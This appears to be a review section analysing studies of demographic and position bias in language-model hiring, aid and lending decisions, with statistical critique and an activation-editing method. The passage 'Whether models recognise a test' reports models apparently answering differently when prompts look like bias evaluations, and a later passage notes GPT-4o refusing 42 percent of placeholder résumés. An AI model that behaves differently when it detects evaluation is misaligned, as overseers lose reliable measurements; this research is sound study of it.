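Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied the same test to four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. When they tested each job posting separately, an average of 3.7 percent of tests showed an uneven split. When they combined the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7 percent, which they attribute mainly to the test's greater sensitivity in larger samples. Wilson and Caliskan also ran one test per occupation, so their 85 percent partly reflects the size of their samples.

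The favoured group varied by model. Cohere's model selected White women most often for 48 percent of the postings and Black men most often for 4 percent. Mistral's selected White men most often for 73 percent and White women most often for 5 percent.

Seshadri and colleagues also measured exclusion, the share of top-ranked résumés that drop out of the top group after an edit. When they replaced a name with one signalling a different race or gender, 46 percent of the top five dropped out, on average across the models. But replacing a name with another from the same group had a very similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73 percent of the top five under Mistral's model, and adding ten simulated typing errors also changed the rankings.

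Some of this instability is expected. When many résumés are almost equally similar to the job, small differences in wording partly determine which ones reach the top five, and almost any edit can push one out. A résumé dropping out after a name change is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias against a group. Comparing the two directions of change is more informative, because instability alone should affect both equally. With Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's removed 63 percent of the top-five résumés, while changing women's names to men's removed 28 percent, so this model favoured men. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name was changed to a man's.

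An employer might then have a chat model summarise the remaining résumés. Seshadri and colleagues tested six such models by comparing summaries of the same résumé under different names. They measured how easy the summaries were to read, how long they took to read, and how positive, subjective and respectful they were. Changing the gender made a significant difference in at most about 3 percent of the statistical tests, and changing the race did so in at most about 20 percent. The researchers conclude that, in the worst case, roughly 20 percent of the remaining candidates would be portrayed less favourably. This does not follow, because the 20 percent is a share of tests rather than candidates. The figure also does not show which race the summaries favoured.

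### Choosing between a man and a woman

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 chat models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to choose the better-qualified candidate. Language models wrote all the résumés and job descriptions. The experiment covered 70 professions with ten job descriptions each, and each model saw every pair of résumés twice, with the names swapped the second time. About 0.4 percent of the 30,800 requests across all models produced no valid choice.

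The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of cases and the man in 43.1 percent. All 22 models significantly favoured women. The combined results for each profession also significantly favoured women, except in carpentry, where the lean towards women was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women. Because each pair had one winner, the percentages are also selection rates. They differ by 13.8 points, and the impact ratio for men is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

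Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. Adding pronouns to one candidate's name raised that candidate's share to 53.0 percent, and helped both men and women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman, the models chose A 52.3 percent of the time. When he alternated the labels between the sexes, the models chose men and women equally often, which confirms that the gender gap came from the names.

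When the same models rated each résumé alone from 1 to 10, the gap almost vanished. Women averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and no single model showed a significant difference. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 52.5 percent of the time. In the forced choices, the models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time, as one would expect if whole-number ratings are too coarse to show small preferences that still affect a forced choice.

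A second report, Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, extends the method to other decisions. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. The two medical decisions, an organ transplant and priority for treatment, showed no significant difference. When the outcome was harmful, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. A habit of naming the woman would have led them to pick her more often for harmful outcomes too, so their choices depended on whether the outcome was good or bad for the person. Differences between racial and ethnic groups were tiny, and were not significant in most models.

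### Separating position from gender

In Rozado's hiring experiment, the order of the candidates in the prompt had a larger effect than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that position. In an audit that always put the woman first, this preference would have been indistinguishable from a preference for women.

Suppose the preferences simply add up. Women get 6.9 points more than an even 50 percent, and whoever comes first gets 13.5 points more. The results would then be:

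| Order in the prompt | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man first | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Average of both orders | 56.9% | 43.1% |

An auditor who used only the first order would report a gap of 40.8 points in favour of women. With only the second, the gap would be 13.2 points in favour of men. Using both orders equally often cancels the effect of position and leaves a lean towards women of 6.9 points from an even split. The effect of position is 13.5 points, which is half the difference between the woman's two rates, (70.4 − 43.4) / 2.

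Swapping the order corrects the average but not the individual decisions. In this example, reversing the order would change the winner in at least 27 of every 100 pairs, and an employer who asked only once would not know which ones. The employer could ask in both orders and treat a pair as tied whenever the answers differ.

Position effects persist in 2026 models, though the favoured position varies. Roy and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified by design. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's résumé came second. The increase was 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker candidate was more likely to win in that order, but the models could also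 declare a tie, so some of the cases in which the stronger candidate wasn't chosen may have been ties.

Roy and colleagues also showed the models lists of four candidates in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was still the most likely to be selected, but their chances fell the nearer they were to the top of the list. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the first of four candidates ranked 0.11 places higher on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

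An employer therefore cannot assume that the same end of the list always has the advantage. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier work, asking the model several times with the candidates in different random orders. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical as the list grows, since ten candidates can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Rotating the list puts each of the ten in every position once with only ten prompts, but the candidates keep mostly the same neighbours.

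### Chosen more often but paid less

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on both selection and pay. For selection, they named an occupation, listed eight first names and asked for the best candidate. The names represented White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They told the model that the candidates had similar education and experience, and provided no résumés. GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. These counts don't show how large the lead was in each occupation.

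To test for pay differences, the researchers gave the models one candidate at a time and asked for a salary. In one version, the prompt gave only a name and an occupation. GPT-3.5 offered women significantly more than men in three occupations and significantly less in one, while Llama 3 offered them significantly less in eleven and more in one. In the other version, the prompt included a biography from which the researchers had removed signs of gender. They used 20 biographies in each of 28 occupations and combined each biography with 320 names. Where the difference was significant, the models offered candidates with women's names less than those with men's names, except for rappers with both models and DJs and fashion models with Llama 3. The significant gaps averaged 0.73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 1.17 percent for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 offered White women significantly less than White men in 19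 occupations and significantly more in none.

The models' preference for White women in selection therefore did not extend to pay. Black men rarely came top in selection, but when the prompt included a biography, both models offered them significantly higher pay than White men in 16 occupations.

Nghiem and colleagues argue that asking a model to choose among several candidates magnifies preferential treatment, and that employers should avoid doing so. Their experiment cannot establish this effect, because the two tasks differed in both the number of candidates and the kind of decision. The model chose whom to hire in one task and what to pay in the other.

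### Candidates who change the contest without winning it

In a comparison, a candidate's chances can also depend on who else is in the prompt. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. In one example, a nurse needs experience in clinical decision-making and in patient care, and both matter equally:

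| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

C is worse than A in both respects but better than B on patient care. Adding C should not affect the choice between A and B, yet it made the models more likely to choose the candidate in A's role. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and C is the decoy. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates, so order does not explain them. The effect appeared in every job with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. A detailed warning about decoys did not reliably remove it.

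The decoy influenced GPT-3.5 mainly when it was the same sex as the better candidate. In two jobs, a male decoy reduced the chances of the woman who was better than him. A pool with many men could therefore help a strong man by supplying weaker candidates who resemble him. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no consistent difference. Rating each résumé in a separate prompt avoids this effect, because the prompt doesn't include the decoy.

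### Applying the results to real shortlists

Rozado's pairs resemble the last round of hiring, when an employer has narrowed the field to a few similar finalists. Candidates differ more in earlier rounds, so a small preference decides fewer contests. In Rozado's results, being a woman multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.32. If this multiplier also applied to unequal pairs, and the stronger of two candidates of the same sex won 90 percent of the time, a stronger woman would beat a weaker man 92 percent of the time and a stronger man would beat a weaker woman 87 percent of the time. The gap in favour of women would be 5 points, compared with 13.8 when the candidates are equally strong. Rozado did not test unequal pairs, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

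A large pool can have the opposite effect, because a small difference in average scores matters more when the employer selects a smaller share of candidates. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of men and women, their scores follow bell curves, and women average 0.09 standard deviations higher, a difference Rozado calls negligible. If the employer interviews the top 10 percent, 10.8 percent of women and 9.2 percent of men get interviews, an impact ratio for men of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 1 percent, the ratio falls to 0.79. This assumes that scores are fine enough to separate the best candidates, which whole-number ratings often are not.

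Comparing every pair of applicants directly is rarely practical. A pool of 200 applicants contains 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 prompts if each pair appears in both orders. An employer could instead use retrieval to cut the pool and have a chat model compare those who remain. Seshadri and colleagues studied a two-stage design, retrieval followed by summaries, but measured each stage separately. They based the design on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. An audit of only the finalists would miss any group that retrieval had already removed.

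## Experiments that vary the form of the question

Audits of language models have produced conflicting results about which groups benefit. The audits also differ in their models, applicants, names and questions, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences explains the conflict. A better way to test the effect of the question is to give the same models the same applications and change only the question.

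The question can take three forms. An auditor can ask a model to rate one applicant, for example from 1 to 5, to make a yes-or-no decision about one applicant, or to compare several applicants by ranking them or dividing a sum of money among them. For the third form, the auditor also has to choose how similar the applicants are.

### Transparent and disguised audits

In a transparent audit, the applicants visibly differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. An employer would hardly ever receive four copies of one résumé under the names Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim, and the set is obviously a test of racial bias. In a disguised audit, the applicants also differ in other ways, so no single prompt looks like a test.

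Disguise creates a problem of its own. If Emily also has the better résumé, ranking her above Aisha shows nothing about race. Auditors solve this with a Graeco-Latin square, a set of prompts that balances the combinations. In this example, résumé 1 is the strongest and résumé 4 the weakest:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, résumé 1 | Black, résumé 2 | Hispanic, résumé 3 | Asian, résumé 4 |
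| B | Black, résumé 3 | White, résumé 4 | Asian, résumé 1 | Hispanic, résumé 2 |
| C | Hispanic, résumé 4 | Asian, résumé 3 | White, résumé 2 | Black, résumé 1 |
| D | Asian, résumé 2 | Hispanic, résumé 1 | Black, résumé 4 | White, résumé 3 |

Across the four prompts, each group is assigned each résumé once and appears in each position once. A model that ranks by quality alone therefore gives each group an average rank of 2.5. Suppose the model makes one exception, in prompt B, and ranks the White applicant with résumé 4 above the Black applicant with résumé 3. The average rank becomes 2.25 for White applicants and 2.75 for Black applicants, a gap of half a place in favour of White applicants. The auditor can calculate this gap without knowing which résumé is best.

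Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally left out this balance when they reworded the instructions for some of their hiring applications. Under one new wording, they paired the Black names with weaker applications, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. The average rating was 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names. When they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

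### FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied the question in a study of charitable aid. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide to their length and content. Each appeal had a version for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, which gave 600 requests. Only the names signalled race and gender, and Lukk chose names that people had rated as similarly competent and hardworking.

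Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests on a scale of 1 to 5. They also ranked the requests within bundles of two to five and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each bundle.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 points higher and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference from White claimants. All of these gaps are small. A gap of 0.067 places would result if an Asian claimant dropped one place in one ranking out of fifteen.

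The direction therefore reversed for Asian claimants, but the cause cannot be identified from Lukk's design. Each rating prompt contained one request and each ranking prompt contained several, so the number of claimants changed along with the kind of answer.

The models divided the money much less equally in disguised bundles than in transparent ones. In transparent bundles, the median model gave every claimant an equal share every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in only about a third of the bundles that varied race. In disguised bundles, the median model split the money equally only 2 percent of the time when race varied and 28 percent when gender varied. The average gap between White claimants and each other racial group rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones, and the average gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

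These averages ignore which group each model favoured, so they do not show that minorities received less. Chance also inflates them, because random gaps add up even when they run in opposite directions. If the amounts in disguised bundles had a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race or the appeal itself, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than $50 with the 120 bundles that each model received. Equal shares produce no random gaps, so part of the increase from $36 to $121 may not reflect bias.

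The reason for a person's need mattered far more than race or gender. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job. Those who had caused their own hardship received $691 more than claimants with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Claimants with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they had begun to address it, although much of this figure comes from Grok 4.20, which gave them $3,508 more. The ordering was almost the same for every model and task.

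Favouring some causes of need over others is not disparate treatment by race or gender, but it could have a disparate impact if some causes of hardship were more common in some groups. Lukk's design rules this out by giving every group every cause equally often.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each field from a public benchmark and paired each profile with the 40 names Lukk used. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

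The models rated each application from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision about whether to shortlist the applicant, approve the credit or escalate the patient to urgent care. They also ranked applications in bundles of four, and could declare ties. There were four kinds of bundle:

| Bundle | Content of the four applications | Difference between the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | identical | names signalling four races |
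| Irrelevant detail | identical except for the detail | a hobby or neighbourhood |
| Disguised | four levels of quality | names signalling four races |
| Placebo | four levels of quality | names from one race and gender |

The placebo bundles show how large an apparent gap the method produces when no group difference exists. The study took 40,726 requests, including later additions.

The researchers' primary test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reversed between ratings and disguised rankings. It did not reverse, and it differed between the two formats by only 0.01 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.15 to 0.17). None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. These covered every combination of three fields, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic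 and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men).

The ratings still slightly favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring, 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage. The hiring gap was about half the size of Lukk's. The hiring and lending gaps would be significant without the correction, so a small advantage in ratings remains plausible.

In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants. They shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. That is a difference of about one shortlisting in the 600 decisions made for each group. If those decisions had been unrelated, the margin of error would have been nearly 6 points. It was much smaller because the models almost always gave a profile the same answer whatever the name. Perhaps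 few of the 12 profiles were close enough to the borderline for a name to matter.

### What a null result can exclude

An experiment that is too small will usually find nothing, even if a gap exists. A null result is therefore informative only if the auditor states how large a gap the experiment could have detected. One such limit is the minimum detectable effect, the size at which a real gap would be found significant four times out of five. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. For the disguised hiring rankings, the minimum detectable effect was 0.25 places, almost four times the gap of 0.067 that Lukk reported, so the experiment as first planned would probably have missed a gap of that size.

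Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals around both estimates included zero. The analysis therefore detects large gaps reliably, but not gaps of the size in dispute. This check tests only the statistics and cannot show whether a model hides a preference when it answers.

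An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, and concludes that the true gap is smaller than the margin only if the data rule out anything larger:

*estimate ± 1.645 × standard error must lie entirely between −margin and +margin*

For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 places, the gap Lukk found between Asian and White claimants. Their original 150 hiring bundles failed the test because the interval reached 0.174 places. They then added 600 bundles, which lowered the standard error to 0.027. The combined estimate was 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants. The interval ran from 0.036 in favour of White applicants to 0.052 in favour of Black applicants, which is inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to add bundles after seeing the first estimate, and they kept the result apart from the 36 planned comparisons.

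They did not extend the rankings for lending and triage, where the standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083. Even with estimates of exactly zero, the intervals would have reached 0.077 and 0.137 places, outside the margin. The exclusion for rankings therefore covers only hiring.

For ratings, the margin was Lukk's 0.09 points, and the intervals for all three fields fell within it. The interval for hiring reached 0.084, so any advantage for Black applicants there is smaller than the one in aid requests.

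### Where the two studies still differ

| Comparison | Lukk, aid requests | Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, Black and White | 0.09 points in favour of Black claimants | 0.047 points in favour of Black applicants, not significant after correction |
| Rankings, Black and White | no detectable gap | 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants, not significant |
| Rankings, Asian and White | 0.067 places in favour of White claimants | no significant gap |
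| Yes-or-no decisions, Black and White | not tested | 0.2 percentage points in favour of White applicants, not significant |
| Dividing $10,000 | average race gap of $36 when transparent, $121 when disguised | not tested |

Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence test rules out a ranking gap of 0.067 places between Black and White job applicants. They describe it as excluding any ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but the published penalty fell on Asian claimants, and Lukk had found none for Black claimants. A penalty of that size for Asian applicants could still exist. The primary test has the same weakness, since they looked for a reversal in a group that had not shown a full one.

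Vohra and Ravikiran point out that Lukk's prompt asked for a strict order while theirs allowed ties, so the reversal might depend on forcing the model to choose. This could matter in transparent bundles, but it is a weaker explanation for disguised ones, where the Asian penalty in Lukk's data was larger (0.075 places, against 0.050 in transparent bundles). In disguised race bundles, Lukk's models declared ties only 0.06 percent of the time, despite the instruction to give a strict order, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared none, even though ties were allowed.

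When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original materials to their five models, the Asian penalty in rankings was 0.064 places and the Black advantage in ratings was 0.193 points. Both results are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. If the effect is real, something about the aid requests themselves may produce it, but neither study identifies what.

The format of the question also can't explain most of the disagreement among earlier audits. Among the studies in Lukk's own review that showed models one applicant at a time, two found an advantage for minorities or women and four found a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues asked every model the same yes-or-no question and still found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names while several later models favoured Black ones.

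### Ties and forced choices

The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked all the applications in a bundle as tied whenever they were identical except for the names or the hobbies. A transparent ranking that allows ties therefore yields no estimate of a racial gap, so all the evidence has to come from the disguised bundles.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how much the results depend on whether models may declare a tie. Nine open-weight models chose between résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. When ties were prohibited, comparisons with an Anglo candidate produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe adverse impact, and the models strongly preferred the candidate listed first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of pairs.

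A forced choice can also reveal a real preference, although Chen and Xiao call the forced result an artefact. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open-weight models the same questions in two ways. In one set of questions about who should receive a benefit, Llama 3.1 70B showed no gender preference when asked about a woman and a man separately. When it had to pick one of them, it chose the woman about 89 percent of the time, averaged over both orders. Other models showed a much weaker preference, and Qwen3-30B showed almost none. The difference between the two ways of asking disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

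Reasoning made forced choices more lopsided. Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 percentage points when it reasoned step by step, and by 24 when Marcuzzi and colleagues told it to answer directly. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite effect when models rated applicants one at a time. Turning reasoning on reduced the advantage of Black applicants from 0.075 points to 0.009 in the two models they tried.

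A model that picks neither group may still favour one. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, is already used to score job candidates. On questions with too little information to answer, Jev chose "unknown" 99.5 percent of the time, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes. The questions were about stereotypes, not hiring decisions.

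A bias that appears only when a model must choose between candidates it rates equally can affect hiring if the employer lets the model break ties. For example, when the software must return one name for a single interview, the model's choice determines who gets it. The bias has no effect if the employer settles ties by coin toss.

The order of the list also matters in disguised rankings. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, being listed first had a larger effect than any demographic difference, but the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. This evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in their title that the audit decides the verdict.

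### Whether models recognise a test

Lukk suggests three reasons why models divided money equally in transparent bundles. The models may infer that someone is testing them for bias. The prompt may resemble bias tests in their training data, which could produce careful answers without any such inference. Or equal shares may be the right answer when needs are identical.

Lukk considers the behaviour specific to race and gender, because the median model split the money equally in only 3 percent of transparent bundles that varied the cause of need. But the cause of need, unlike a name, can be a reason to give people different amounts. Vohra and Ravikiran's bundles that varied hobbies are a fairer comparison, and the models tied the applicants in all of those too. This favours the simpler explanation that models treat otherwise identical applications alike.

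This is inconclusive, because the models also took the hobby bundles for bias tests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words, and the researchers searched the answer for keywords.

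| Bundle | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

When given the list, the models usually chose "fairness test" for the disguised bundles. But they chose it slightly more often for the placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast to detect, so the list apparently suggested the answer. Without the list, the models almost never described a disguised bundle as a bias test. The true rate of recognition probably lies between the two figures, since a model might notice a test without mentioning it and the researchers did not validate their keyword search. Both versions also record what a model says about a request afterwards, which may not be what influenced its ranking.

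In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied the cues in prompts that asked six open-weight models to complete sentences about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test instruction. Gao and Kreiss argue that this change does not require awareness of being tested, since models could have learned that text about gender bias tends to use neutral pronouns.

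*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, in which every prompt began with a note that it was part of a model evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias. The researchers infer that the models had not already been treating the prompts as tests, because if they had, the note should have made no difference. The experiment concerned bias from a model's own values, not from an applicant's race or gender. Adding the same note to a disguised hiring audit would show whether recognizing a test changes whom the model selects for an interview, but neither Lukk nor Vohra and Ravikiran report trying this.

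## Experiments with realistic hiring prompts

An employer's prompt usually includes details beyond a résumé and a question, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, how selective to be, and an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that treat candidates evenly without these details still do so when they are added.

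The experiments used 111 résumés of information technology workers. Each résumé appeared under names and pronouns signalling a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, and the model answered Yes or No to whether the candidate should get an interview. The realistic prompt named Meta as the employer, listed three cities and included a long passage about company culture from Meta's careers website. Other versions used General Motors or Palantir. Some prompts also included a statement that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent of the profession.

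Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- Tamkin and colleagues' warning against discriminating in either direction
- advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
- a long statement on fairness, which warned against replacing one bias with another

The table shows the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, when models answered without explaining their answers. Each figure is an average over the four instructions, calculated from the paper's appendix.

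| Model | Race gap, bare prompt | Race gap, Meta text | Gender gap, bare prompt | Gender gap, Meta text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 for Black candidates | 11.6 for Black candidates | 0.3 for men | 6.8 for women |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.7 for White candidates | 10.3 for Black candidates | 0.9 for women | 2.6 for women |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 for Black candidates | 8.9 for Black candidates | 1.1 for women | 4.9 for women |
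| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 for Black candidates | 8.4 for Black candidates | 0.7 for women | 2.6 for women |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 for Black candidates | 6.6 for Black candidates | 3.8 for women | 6.1 for women |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 for Black candidates | 3.8 for Black candidates | 0.2 for women | 2.0 for women |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 for Black candidates | 2.1 for Black candidates | 0.2 for women | 0.3 for women |

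With the Meta text, Mistral Small accepted 46 percent of Black candidates and 34 percent of White candidates. The impact ratio for White candidates is 0.75, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. On the bare prompt, GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points, although Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps as close to zero.

The paper's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the four instructions were independent samples, even though all four used the same résumés. The experiment also covered only one occupation, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description.

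### Which details matter

Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, location and culture text at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were causing the bias and deleted them, but the three commercial models still favoured Black candidates and women by similar amounts. Palantir's text, with a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black candidates and women.

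The separate test of the selectivity rule used only prompts that asked for a brief explanation before the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly every candidate under the rule.

| Model, with a brief explanation | Race gap, Meta text | Race gap, Meta text and selectivity rule | Gender gap, Meta text | Gender gap, Meta text and selectivity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
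| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 for Black candidates | 7.7 for Black candidates | 0.2 for men | 3.3 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 for Black candidates | 7.2 for Black candidates | 1.0 for women | 7.8 for women |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 for Black candidates | 4.6 for Black candidates | 3.8 for women | 7.8 for women |

According to the paper, asking for an explanation eliminated the racial bias and the selectivity rule brought it back. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but more than half of GPT-4o's racial gap remained when the prompt asked for an explanation, and the rule widened that gap by less than a percentage point. The rule had more effect on GPT-4o's treatment of men. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o accepted 24 percent of women and 16 percent of men, an impact ratio of 0.67 for men.

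A more detailed prompt does not always produce a larger gap. When the prompt combined General Motors' text with the selectivity rule, the four open-weight models favoured Black candidates by 2.5 to 5.7 points. Mistral Small's gap was about half what it was with the Meta text alone.

### Whether anti-bias instructions help

Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment shows that gaps can persist despite such instructions, but not whether the instructions made the gaps smaller. No single instruction produced the smallest gap for every model. With the Meta text, Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 4.1 points under Tamkin and colleagues' warning and by 13.0 to 14.9 points under the other three instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 10.8 points under that warning and by 5.4 points under the advice about hidden assumptions.

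Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether telling models to disregard name and gender completely would reduce bias. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher than men's without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it. The change was not statistically significant, and the margin of error excludes a reduction of more than about 0.07 points. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

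Replacing the name with a placeholder removed the gap because it made the man's and woman's prompts identical. But GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder. The other models scored the two prompts differently in 17 percent of the identical pairs, even with random variation switched off, so some reversals in name experiments are noise.

Other changes in wording have equally unpredictable effects. In Keita and colleagues' salary study, switching from the regular recruiter to the senior expert significantly changed the gap in favour of men in nine of 15 comparisons, narrowing it by up to $1,004 for DeepSeek and widening it by up to $992 for Llama. Gao and Kreiss edited the prompts from two published tests of gender bias to mention gender more prominently, which significantly changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed it.

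### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's internal calculations, rather than only instructing the model not to use it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the activations for prompts about Black and White candidates differ in a consistent way, that difference defines a direction, and moving every token's activations to the same point along that direction removes the distinction.

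To find the direction, they used Tamkin and colleagues' machine-written decision scenarios, which are separate from the résumés. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number by its usual variation. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. With *v* for an activation, *u* for the direction and *b* for the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit is:

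*edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u*

The product *v · u* gives the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the group averages lie at 1 and 3, so the midpoint is 2. An activation of (4, 2) lies at 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, which is 2 beyond the midpoint. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.8, 0.4), which lies at the midpoint. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and layer.

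They edited only the four open-weight models, because the method requires access to activations. With the Meta text, the average racial gap fell to 0.6 points or less in every model. The largest remaining gender gap was 2.4 points in favour of women, in Mistral Small. The paper's statement that the edit always reduced bias below 2.5 points refers to averages over the four instructions. Under one of these instructions, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

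Swapping the names had already shown that the names caused the original gaps, and the edit adds evidence about how. The direction came from different texts and prompts, yet neutralising it nearly closed the gap on real résumés. This suggests that the models relied on a general representation of race rather than a peculiarity of a few names. That representation might still include other things that names signal, such as social class. The paper's tables include no comparable edit along an unrelated direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the activations shrinks the gap.

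### The college test

Karvonen and Marks then removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. With the Meta text, Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points, Gemma 3 27B by 2.6 and Gemma 2 27B by 2.3.

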